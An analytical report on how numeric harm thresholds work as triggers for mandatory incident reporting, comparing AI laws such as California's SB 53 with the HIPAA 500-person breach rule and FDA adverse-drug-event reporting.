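# Numeric harm thresholds as triggers for mandatory AI incident reporting

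## What a reporting trigger consists of and what the number in it decides

Incident-reporting laws require an organisation to tell an authority when something goes wrong, for example when a hospital loses patient files or a drug injures the people who take it. China, the European Union, California and New York have enacted such rules for artificial intelligence. The trigger is the condition that creates the duty to report. Some triggers specify a kind of event, such as any death. Others, called numeric harm thresholds, specify an amount of harm in people, records or dollars, and the duty begins when the total reaches that amount.

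US health privacy law sets a reporting threshold at 500 people. A hospital that exposes patients' records must write to every affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach, whatever its size. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. If it affects fewer, the hospital may log the breach and report it after the end of the calendar year, so a breach discovered in early January can take fourteen months to reach the department. The two groups differ far more in how often the regulator investigates them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 lists 663 breaches affecting 500 or more people and 74,299 smaller ones. The office opened investigations into all 663 and into two of the smaller ones.

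Reporting to an authority and public disclosure are separate duties, and a law may impose either without the other. The U.S. Code requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to publish a list naming each organisation with a breach affecting more than 500 people. On that wording, a breach affecting exactly 500 must be reported promptly to the regulator but need not appear on the list. Under California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the legislature and the governor receive a yearly summary with the names removed.

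SB 53 also contains scope thresholds, which determine who the law applies to. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The statute's harm threshold, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage, helps determine what those developers must report. The two kinds of threshold can use the same unit. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with 45 million monthly users, which is a scope threshold even though it counts people.

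*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. It recommends checking when the quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. This advice was meant for scope thresholds, and harm thresholds do worse on all three points. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but nobody can count injuries until they happen, the count may take months, and often the only party able to make it is the one that would have to report.

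### The elements of a trigger

A trigger has eight elements, and the number is only one of them.

| Element | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | What the organisation counts | A person whose records a breach involves |
| Number | How many units are enough | 500 |
| Aggregation rule | Which events the organisation adds together | SB 53: harm "arising from a single incident" |
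| Time window | The period over which it adds them | Neither law sets one; each total covers one breach or one incident |
| Standard of causation | How closely the harm must trace back to the product | SB 53: the model must "materially contribute" |
| Moment of knowledge | What starts the clock | Discovery of the breach or incident |
| Deadline | How long the organisation then has | 60 days for health breaches, 15 days under SB 53 |
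| Recipient | Who receives the report | HHS; the California Office of Emergency Services |

Small changes in the wording of these elements can matter as much as a change in the number. Aggregation is one example. The duty to notify HHS depends on the total number of people in a breach, while a further duty to tell the news media applies only if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. If a hospital's breach affects 900 patients spread evenly over three states, the count is 900 for HHS but only 300 in each state for the media, so the hospital need not tell the media.

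The definition of the unit can also let companies leave incidents unreported. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap, according to a 2023 study by Kesari cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

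The health rule and SB 53 treat doubt about causation differently. Under the health rule, doubt leads to a report, because unauthorised access counts as a breach unless the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that it compromised the data. SB 53 has no such presumption. A developer has to judge whether its model materially contributed to a death, which means judging what would have happened without the model. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who catalogue AI failures from public sources, warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that this may be impossible to determine, and that even developers hold imperfect records of what their systems did.

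A numeric threshold also makes it harder to say when an organization knows it must report. A hospital may discover an intrusion on a Monday and learn six weeks later that it involved more than 500 people. The health rule's 60 days run from discovery of the breach, so the hospital has to count the people affected within that time. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery of the "critical safety incident". Where that incident consists of harm above the threshold, a developer could argue that the 15 days start only once it has established that the harm exceeds the threshold. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe AI incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details in later amendments, which would partly ease this problem.

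### The general form

Most numeric triggers are versions of one inequality. An organisation must report when

Σₖ w(k) · n(k) ≥ T within W

Here k indexes the kinds of harm on the law's list, n(k) is the number of harms of kind k across the events the aggregation rule groups together, w(k) is the weight of one such harm, T is the threshold, and W is the time window.

In a plain count, every weight is 1, so the sum is the number of harms, regardless of their severity. Under the health-breach rule, for example, a patient whose address leaks and a patient whose psychiatric notes leak each add 1 to the total. Anything not on the list effectively has weight 0, which usually includes near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not.

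Suppose instead that a law gives a death the weight 10 and a serious injury the weight 2, and sets T at 20. Two deaths, ten serious injuries, or one death and five serious injuries would each reach the threshold. Under a plain count with the same T, none of these would, since the totals are 2, 10 and 6, but twenty sprained wrists would if the law counted sprains. A trigger that looks categorical, such as "report any death", has the same form, with w(death) equal to T. If a law sets separate limits for casualties and money, each needs its own test, and an incident that reaches 90% of both limits meets neither.

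The formula has no term for exposure, the amount of use that produced the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and causes one countable harm in every ten million, or ten harms a day. With T at 500 and no time window, the developer must report after 50 days, and any product with a harm rate above zero will eventually reach the threshold. With a 30-day window, the total levels off at 300 and the developer never has to report. A window thus turns the threshold into a limit on the pace of harm, here about 17 harms a day, but the threshold still doesn't measure danger per use. A rival product that is ten times as dangerous per conversation, with a hundredth as many conversations, would cause one harm a day and stay far below that limit.

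The reporter also may not learn of every harm in n(k). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how much a system is used, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report it. If a developer learns of one harm in five, a threshold of 500 is reached only after about 2,500 harms. They propose specifying, before any counting, who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm and over what period. A statute that fixed all of these would leave much less to argue about, but someone would still have to supply the exposure figures, which are not public for most AI products.

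### Missed incidents and trivial reports

A threshold can fail by letting a serious incident go unreported or by bringing in more trivial reports than anyone can use. If nothing else in the trigger changes, raising the threshold T leaves more serious incidents unreported, and lowering it brings in more trivial reports. To reduce both problems, a legislator has to change the unit, the weights or the aggregation rule used to calculate the total.

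The severity of this trade-off depends on how harm is distributed. It is mild for health breaches because their sizes are so uneven. In the 2024 figures from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, breaches affecting fewer than 500 people made up 99% of reports but only 0.14% of people affected. One breach involved about 192 million people. A regulator who looks only at breaches of 500 or more therefore misses very few of the people affected. If harm were spread across thousands of small incidents, a threshold would miss much of it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe an ongoing dispute about this for AI in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A wider reporting duty burdens both companies and authorities, but some researchers favour one because certain harms look insignificant in isolation and become severe in aggregate.

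The right balance also depends on what the reports are for. Early warning calls for a low threshold and a short deadline, and probably for some weight on near misses, because waiting for harm to accumulate delays the warning. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A trigger set at major harm would have excluded nearly all the incidents the hospital could learn from. For statistics, completeness and a consistent definition from year to year matter more than speed, so a yearly log is enough if someone also measures exposure.

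A regulator can hold a company accountable only if the threshold is clear enough to prove that the company crossed it and failed to report. A number makes this easier to prove than a phrase does. When US rules left it unclear which safety-defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Enforceable duties can also change behaviour. The Kesari study found that mandatory breach reporting to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

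Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, describe a reporting system along seven dimensions: its policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. A numeric harm threshold sets only how far the risk must have materialised before the duty to report begins. In their account, mandatory duties generally cover severe harm, and voluntary channels have to cover less severe harm. They also found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes.

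The best-known voluntary channel is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports, and it has received more than two million reports since 1975. The model has not worked as well elsewhere. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete closely and already share little. If they are right, a high mandatory threshold for AI would leave more of the incidents below it unreported than a similar threshold does in aviation.

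Bommasani and colleagues would start with a small, tightly defined set of reportable harms and widen it as reports come in, because overly broad criteria in other fields have produced so many unimportant reports that important ones were hard to find. They pair mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* for a further channel open to the public and journalists, saying that each channel misses incidents when it operates alone. Starting narrow is sensible if the authority does revise the criteria. But mandatory reports will cover only the harms already on the list, so the case for widening it has to come from users, journalists and the public.

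### One incident or many

Applying a harm threshold requires knowing where an incident stops. This is usually obvious for a plane crash but often isn't for a model that millions of people use at the same time, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it is spread over many people or many separate deployments.

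How incidents are grouped can decide whether a threshold is ever met. Suppose the same flaw in a model injures one person in each of 600 conversations. If all injuries from the same flaw count as one incident, that incident has 600 victims and meets a 500-person trigger. But if each conversation counts as a separate incident, each has only one victim and none meets the trigger, however long the flaw persists.

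Editors of incident databases have had to decide whether to record related harms as one umbrella event or as separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe this tension in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be one incident or a separate incident for every family. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Their database has a proposed category for repeated failures, the "incident variant", which is a case with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident.

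Inconsistent grouping can obscure what a count is meant to measure. Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. But a few of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users, so the number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

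Grouping harms by common cause seems the most defensible rule for AI, because one flaw in one model is also what a developer would fix. But the developer may not know that 600 complaints share a cause until well into an investigation, and it has some reason to postpone the finding that would trigger its duty to report. Grouping by model version avoids this problem because the version is known from the start, but it combines unrelated failures, so a widely used model would cross almost any fixed threshold. SB 53 refers to a "single incident" but does not define the term.

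## Data breaches: the 500-person line in US health law

Since September 2009, American hospitals, insurers and their contractors have reported data breaches under the breach notification rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which sets a threshold of 500 people. A single incident is easier to define for data breaches than for AI, because a breach usually starts with one intrusion or mistake. Organisations have still had trouble counting the people affected, and one intrusion at a contractor can lead to many separate reports.

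### What the rule requires

The eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules forbid and that compromises the information's security or privacy. It makes exceptions when an employee opens the wrong file in good faith while doing their job, when two authorised colleagues share a record by accident, and when a document reaches someone who could not reasonably have kept the information. The first two exceptions apply only if the information goes no further. The rule does not cover information encrypted to the government's standard.

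In all other cases, an organisation that wants to rebut the presumption of a breach must weigh at least four factors: the nature of the information and how easily it identifies someone, who received it, whether that person took or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

After a breach, the organisation counts everyone whose information it knows or reasonably believes was involved. It doesn't need proof that a thief read a particular file or that a patient lost anything. The 60-day limit starts on the first day any employee or agent, other than the culprit, knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so managers can't postpone the deadline by not asking.

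The total number of people affected determines whether an organization must notify HHS promptly or through the yearly log, and it must also notify the news media if enough of them live in one state. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Breach Portal* publicly lists larger breaches, including those affecting exactly 500 people, although the statute requires listing only those affecting more than 500.

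Breaches above and below the 500-person line tend to have different causes. In 2024, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, hacking accounted for 81% of breaches affecting 500 or more people. Among smaller breaches, 94% were unauthorised access or disclosure, 60% involved paper records, and the average breach affected fewer than five people. Many involved test results sent to the wrong patient, or employees who looked up the records of relatives and co-workers. Because the public list includes only the larger breaches, it gives a fairly good picture of hacking but a poor one of snooping by employees.

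### State thresholds and Europe's risk test

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 states have their own breach laws, which would also apply to an AI company that exposed personal data. The states differ on when a company must notify the regulator. An insurance publisher's guide, IRMI's *Breach Notification Laws State Attorney General or Regulator Notice*, lists thresholds of more than 250 people in North Dakota, more than 500 residents in California and Washington, and more than 1,000 in Alabama, Arizona and Hawaii. Indiana, Massachusetts and New York have no threshold, so companies must report every breach those states' laws cover.

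*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency in the United States* (2023) found that 7% of the breaches published by Indiana's attorney general affected more than 500 state residents, compared with 90% in Washington. If Indiana adopted Washington's 500-person threshold, its attorney general could stop hearing about roughly nine in ten of the breaches now on the list. The larger breaches would probably still account for most of the people affected, as they do in the federal figures.

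State laws generally count only their own residents. If a breach affected 10,000 people spread evenly over the 50 states, each state would have 200 victims, too few to reach even North Dakota's threshold. Only states without a threshold would receive notice.

Deadlines also differ. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) found that only 20 states set a numeric deadline for telling consumers. California joined them with SB 446 (2025), which gives companies 30 days to tell consumers. If the breach is above the threshold, they must also tell the attorney general within 15 days of notifying consumers, so the regulator can learn of a breach after the public does.

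The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a risk test instead of a number. An organisation must notify the national data protection authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is likely to be high, and it must document every breach, reported or not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify the authority only when a high risk is likely, and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

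The GDPR works in nearly the opposite way to HIPAA, under which patients always get a letter and the number of people affected determines how soon the regulator must be told. If a clinic emails one patient's psychiatric notes to the patient's employer, the GDPR would almost certainly require a prompt report to the authority. Under HIPAA, the clinic would record the same breach in its yearly log. The drawback of the European test is that the organisation judges the risk itself, and an authority that disagrees has to dispute that judgement instead of citing a numeric threshold. HIPAA also requires some judgement, because its four-factor assessment comes before any counting.

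### Reporting behaviour near 500

Organisations have a reason to want a total below 500. HHS acknowledged in a budget request that it investigated almost none of the smaller breaches, and a lawyer quoted in *Coming in under the line when breaches affect less than 500 individuals* (2011) advised organisations to "count your breaches carefully before reporting". HHS later tried to weaken this incentive. According to *OCR Announces Initiative to More Widely Investigate Breaches* (2016), its regional offices would investigate more small breaches, and could treat an unusual lack of small-breach reports from an organisation as a reason to look more closely. HHS opened only two small-breach investigations for 2024, which suggests that little of this effort remains.

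If organisations were understating their counts to stay below 500, breaches should pile up just under that number, a pattern economists call bunching. No published study seems to have tested for this. The public list contains no breaches below 500, and HHS publishes only summary figures for those. In 2024 there were 74,299 small breaches affecting 340,618 people. These totals are consistent with anywhere from almost no breaches of 400 to 499 people to as many as 667, which is about the number of large breaches that year. HHS could make it possible to test for bunching by publishing the number of reports in each size band.

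Reported breach sizes cluster at the 500-person line. Of the 100 breaches on one page of the HHS Office for Civil Rights list, filed between 22 June and 28 August 2026, 13 have a total of 500 or 501, and only two are between 502 and 599. All 13 were hacking incidents. Most of these 13 totals are probably placeholders, which organisations enter when they believe a breach is large enough to report promptly but don't yet know its size. HHS allows this, asking for an estimate when the number is uncertain and accepting corrections later.

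Organisations often fail to replace placeholder figures with actual totals. Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach “Markers”*, written for the software company Bluesight, found 53 placeholder reports from 2023 that organisations had not updated by the end of that year. By September 2024, 38 of them still showed the placeholder, as did 36 entries from 2019 to 2022. A few of these totals may be accurate, but probably not many. Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, put the median size of 6,612 listed breaches at 3,790 people. *Still in the dark* (2024) describes a placeholder report for a breach that affected almost 25,000 patients, who apparently went eight months without a letter.

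Placeholders have little effect on how well the trigger works. An organisation only has to know that at least 500 people are affected, which it can often tell long before it has an exact count, and HHS investigates whether or not the count is exact. An AI law could similarly require a report once a developer has reason to believe that the harm will pass the threshold, and let the developer supply the number later. Placeholders do make the statistics less reliable, and the errors can be too high or too low. SecurityWeek described a small dermatology clinic in Arizona that appeared on the federal list with 3 million people affected, a figure later changed to 500.

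Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, used news reports, company statements, dark-web forums and official data to identify 374 ransomware attacks on healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021. They could not find 84 of these (22.5%) in the federal breach database. Of the 290 that did appear, 203 (70%) appeared late. The missing attacks may have affected fewer than 500 people, or providers may have thought they didn't have to report attacks that encrypted data without removing it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the threshold.

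Organisations can also misunderstand whom they must count. Haynes Boone's *HIPAA Covered Entity Settles Breach Notification Failure with OCR for $2.175 Million* describes a provider that mailed information about 577 patients to the wrong addresses but reported only eight, because it wrongly left out everyone whose letter contained no diagnosis or other medical details. The error put the reported count below the 500-person line. HHS obtained a $2.175 million settlement, which also covered a missing contract with a vendor.

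### Change Healthcare

The largest placeholder on record came from Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes medical claims for US providers. Hackers attacked it with ransomware in February 2024. The figures below come from HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Date | What Change Healthcare told HHS |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | 500 people affected, as an "approximate number" |
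| 22 October 2024 | About 100 million letters sent |
| 24 January 2025 | About 130 million letters sent; about 190 million people affected |
| 31 July 2025 | About 192.7 million people affected |

The October figure was a count of letters, but a copy of the HHS Office for Civil Rights list from that month shows it as 100,000,000 individuals affected, still under the July filing date. Anyone who took it as the final total would have missed almost half of the people. The count took 17 months from the attack to reach 192.7 million, even though Change Healthcare was counting entries in databases.

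The threshold did not alert the government in this case. Vanwyk notes that HHS opened its investigation in March 2024, four months before the breach report arrived, because the attack had already disrupted care nationwide. The deadlines did not produce fast notice either. The rule gives a vendor 60 days from discovery to notify providers, but at the end of July Change Healthcare had still not formally notified the providers whose patients' data it held. HHS decided that the providers' own 60 days would not begin until they had received the information they needed. That was fair to the providers, who had no other way to count their affected patients, but it meant that the vendor's delay also delayed their deadline.

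A breach of this size can also distort later research. The dataset Ignatovski used covers 2009 to 2025 and totals 637.8 million affected people, but it can't include Change Healthcare at anything near its final size. A single breach affecting 192.7 million people, among 6,612 breaches, would by itself push the standard deviation above 2.3 million, but the study reports 1.1 million. Ignatovski attributes 44.8% of all affected people to breaches involving a vendor, and adding Change Healthcare would raise that share to about 58%.

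### How one vendor's breach becomes many reports

Under HIPAA, the "covered entity", usually a hospital, clinic or insurer, must notify patients and HHS of a breach. A vendor that handles its data, called a "business associate", must tell the covered entity about a breach and, as far as possible, identify the people affected. Each covered entity then counts its own affected patients toward the 500-person line.

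Suppose a thief copies the files of a billing company that serves 40 clinics, taking the records of 300 patients from each clinic. The breach affects 12,000 people, but since each clinic has only 300 victims, each can wait for the yearly log and none appears on the public list. The clinics may instead delegate the reporting to the billing company. Change Healthcare filed on behalf of clients this way, and its final total included only about 1.3 million people whose providers had chosen to send their own notices, according to the trade publication HIPAA Journal. Who agrees to file can therefore determine whether HHS receives one report of a very large breach or 40 reports of small ones.

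After a breach in early 2025, Oracle Health, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, left each client to determine whether it had a breach to report. One client, Union Health, reported that 262,831 patients were affected, according to HIPAA Journal. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 more health systems affected by Oracle Health breach* (2025) covers three more that made their own disclosures. The best available total, reported by HIPAA Journal, is an estimated 2 million people. At one stage, only four states had published figures, and these added up to 14,435.

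Smaller cases are closer to the 500-person line. After an intrusion at another vendor, Doctor Alliance, two branches of the same home-care business filed separately, with 2,071 patients in Lubbock and 666 in Amarillo. With 170 fewer patients, the Amarillo report would not have appeared on the HHS Office for Civil Rights list. A company group's legal structure may also split one breach into smaller reports. On 31 July 2026, three nursing homes in Asheville, North Carolina, each with its own similarly named company, reported hacking incidents affecting 1,045, 1,397 and 1,551 people. All three reports mention a vendor, so this was probably one intrusion.

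A vendor's own report may also cover only part of the harm. Conduent, which runs back-office services for insurers and government agencies, told HHS in October 2025 that a breach had affected 42,616 people. HIPAA Journal now puts the total at 62.2 million, including about 15.5 million in Texas. The first figure was well over the 500-person threshold, but it was less than 0.1% of the current total.

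This kind of division is common. Vendors were involved in 1,950 of the breaches that Ignatovski studied, and in 957 of those the client filed the report. The number of entries on the list therefore can't be used as a count of intrusions, and the list omits every client that filed for itself and had fewer than 500 patients affected. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, although deliberate splitting is a problem in other fields. Like these vendors, AI developers supply many other businesses. If a law required each company that builds an app on a model to count only its own users, one flaw in the model could harm thousands of people without any of the companies reaching the threshold. Requiring the developer to total the harm across apps would avoid this, but only if the app companies had to send it their counts.

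### What makes records countable

Health records are about the easiest unit of harm to count. They are usually stored in a database with names and addresses, so the organisation can count the people affected from its own files without waiting for victims to come forward. The rule counts everyone whose information was exposed, whether or not anyone later misused it, so the organisation does not have to show that the breach caused further harm. An injury, by contrast, has to be noticed, diagnosed and traced to a product, and each step can take months or fail.

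The duty to write to every patient also helps, because a hospital needs a list of names for the letters whatever the size of the breach, and counting them takes almost no extra work. The duty also limits what a hospital can gain from a low count, since leaving someone out means not sending a letter that the law requires. Most AI developers would have no comparable list of people harmed by a model, and a law that set only a threshold would give them little reason to make one.

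The number of people affected is easy to count, but it measures exposure instead of damage. Many people whose records leak suffer no identifiable loss, while a single disclosure can lead to someone losing a job or a marriage. The organisation considers the nature of the information when it assesses whether there was a breach, but after that each person adds one to the total. A lost list of 600 patients' appointment times would therefore count 600 times as much as an employee reading a former partner's psychiatric file.

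A fixed number also treats large and small organisations differently. A clinic with 450 patients could lose every record it holds without reaching 500, while a large hospital would reach it by losing a tiny share of its records. Chief Healthcare Executive's *JAMA Debate Highlights Need for Better Data Breach Stats* describes a dispute over a study that had found more breaches at large and teaching hospitals. Daniel Fabbri and colleagues at Vanderbilt objected that the federal data are biased towards larger organisations, which are more likely to cross the threshold. The list can show where large breaches happen, but it is little help in judging whose records are least safe without the number of patients at each organisation.

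Congress has recognised that records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems, known as Part 2 records, are especially sensitive, and they have their own confidentiality rules. The CARES Act (2020) required a public list of breaches involving these records, which appears on a separate page of the HHS Office for Civil Rights portal. The threshold for that list is also 500 people.

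## Drug safety: single serious cases and statistical signals

US drug companies must report some injuries after a single patient has suffered them. The unit of harm is a patient with a suspected reaction. This is harder to recognise than an exposed record because most illnesses that drugs cause also occur in people who take no drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore combines urgent reports of single cases with statistical searches of all reports. From 1985 to 1997 it also required companies to report increases in the frequency of known reactions.

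### Why one case is enough

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company to report an adverse event to FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it, if the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company has to report the case within 15 days.

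The rule sets a very low standard of causation. It covers events "whether or not considered drug related", and a company that files a report may still deny that its drug caused the harm. The exception is events in a study of a marketed drug, which the company has to report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. SB 53's test of material contribution is much stricter.

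All other reactions go into periodic reports, which companies file every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. This includes fatal reactions if the label already lists them, so FDA may learn of such a death more than a year after the company does.

FDA explained this division in the preamble to its 1985 rule, *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*. Trials before approval show a drug's fairly common effects, but rare ones appear only when far more people take it. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no such case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will lose their livers, and a trigger set at 500 cases would never be reached. A single report may be the first evidence that anything is wrong. FDA thought one more case of a reaction already on the label mattered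 mainly for judging whether the reaction was more common than assumed.

FDA had first proposed a 30-working-day deadline for almost every reaction, serious or trivial. Critics objected that companies and FDA would spend their time processing trivial, known reactions. FDA had reason to listen, since GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, had found a backlog of more than 7,000 reports at the agency in 1982. FDA also rejected requests for a 24-hour deadline for deaths, arguing that most reports would be incomplete.

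Because the trigger depends on the label, deaths from a reaction no longer produce urgent reports once the company has added that reaction to the label. The system is therefore good at detecting new dangers but poor at detecting growth in known ones.

A threshold of one also produces many reports. FDA was receiving almost 40,000 a year in the mid-1980s. For 1996, FDA's *Annual Adverse Drug Experience Report* (1997) gives 159,504 cases, of which 24,815 were 15-day reports. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting* (2026) gives current yearly figures of 1.25 million 15-day reports and 838,000 reports of known or non-serious reactions. The two sets of figures differ in what they include, but 15-day reports seem to have grown from under a sixth of the total to more than half. When more than 3,000 arrive each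 day, labeling a report an "alert" can't do much to direct a reviewer's attention.

### The increased-frequency report

Suppose a drug's label already warns of kidney failure, and doctors begin prescribing the drug at higher doses. Kidney failures could triple without any case counting as unexpected. The 1985 rule addressed this with the "increased frequency" report. Companies had to check periodically how often they received reports of serious, known reactions, and tell FDA within 15 working days of finding a significant increase.

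The test eventually became a doubling. A company divided the number of reports in a period by an estimate of how many people had taken the drug, and compared the result with the same figure for the previous period:

(reports now ÷ patients now) ÷ (reports before ÷ patients before) ≥ 2

Because this trigger took account of exposure, it didn't penalise a drug for being popular.

FDA withdrew the requirement in July 1997 and explained why in the Federal Register (*Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products*, 1997). Increased-frequency reports had rarely led to regulatory action. They had helped identify a small number of safety problems, but FDA could have found each one in other reports, such as the periodic ones. Repeal also brought US rules closer to international guidelines, which placed the discussion of rising frequencies in periodic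 reports. All five public comments FDA received supported the change.

The agency's remaining reason was that the rates were unreliable. Doctors don't report every reaction, and may report one many months after learning of it. Companies estimated the number of patients from sales or production figures, but patients may take a drug long after it is made or sold. If a wholesaler stocked up in one quarter, the apparent rate could fall, then rise again in the next. The patient's illness or another drug may also have caused some reactions.

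The doubling test had further weaknesses that FDA did not mention. If a company receives an average of three reports a quarter, chance alone will produce six or more in about one quarter out of twelve. A company that normally receives 1,000 reports could receive 1,900 with no change in sales and still not reach the threshold, although chance could hardly explain such a jump. Comparing each quarter only with the previous one also misses gradual change. A rate that rises by 40% every quarter will nearly quadruple in a year without ever doubling from one quarter to the next.

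FDA's case for repeal is convincing on data quality but less so on timing. Periodic reports contained the same information, but people might not have noticed it there as soon, particularly for older drugs with only one report a year. Still, if the urgent reports had been giving useful early warnings, some clear examples should have emerged in twelve years.

FDA does use a frequency trigger in clinical trials. Its *Guidance for Industry and Investigators Safety Reporting* (2011) covers the duty to report an increased occurrence of serious suspected reactions. A trial's sponsor knows how many people are taking the drug and follows each of them, so it can calculate a rate without estimating the number of users from sales.

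### Searching the reports for signals

Regulators hold millions of reports but do not reliably know how many patients took each drug, so statisticians compare the reports with each other. If liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, that drug may deserve a closer look.

The standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

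Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number of reports of other reactions to it. For all other drugs in the database, c is the number of reports of the reaction, and d is the number of reports of other reactions.

Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under review | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
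| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 59,700 | 60,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 12 of the drug's 400 reports, or 3%. It accounts for 300 of the 60,000 reports about other drugs, or 0.5%. The PRR is 3% divided by 0.5%, which is 6.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets out a widely used screening rule. A drug and a reaction count as a signal if there are at least 3 cases, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers in the table are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. For each of the four cells, the difference between the actual and expected numbers is squared and divided by the expected number, and the four results are added. In the example, the drug has 12 reported liver failures, compared with about 2.1 expected, and that cell contributes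 nearly all of the total of about 48. Chance alone would produce a value above 4 slightly less than one time in twenty.

The minimum of three cases keeps one or two coincidental reports from counting as a signal. If liver failure made up 0.5% of reports for other drugs, a new drug with ten reports, one of them of liver failure, would have a PRR of 20.

A drug can have a ratio of 6 without multiplying the risk of liver failure by six, or causing liver failure at all. The drug may treat hepatitis, so that many of the people taking it would have developed liver failure anyway. A newspaper story about one death may have led doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the liver. If a scare about rashes brought in 1,200 more reports about the drug, liver failure would fall to 12 of 1,600 reports and the PRR to 1.5. The drug would no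 longer meet the rule, even though its risk had not changed.

Evans and colleagues tried the rule on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs from 1996 to 1998, and it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. A regulator's staff could investigate that many, but the signals would be a poor basis for penalising companies, since most were known reactions.

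EMA, the EU's medicines agency, uses the PRR in its own database of suspected reactions and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a term that does not imply causation. An alternative rule in EMA's catalogue of studies requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.6, so the drug would meet that rule too. But the rule sets no minimum PRR, so a heavily reported drug could qualify at 1.1.

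This screening depends on a low threshold for reporting. The calculation requires b and d, the reports of other reactions, most of which are mild or already known. If companies reported only deaths from new causes, regulators would have far less to compare those deaths with. The periodic reports are therefore useful even if nobody reads most of them individually.

### How many reactions go unreported

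The 15-day deadline applies only to cases a company learns about. A patient has to notice a problem, a doctor has to suspect the drug, and one of them has to tell the company or FDA, which the US rule doesn't require either of them to do. Although the formal threshold is one case, many patients can suffer a reaction before anyone reports it.

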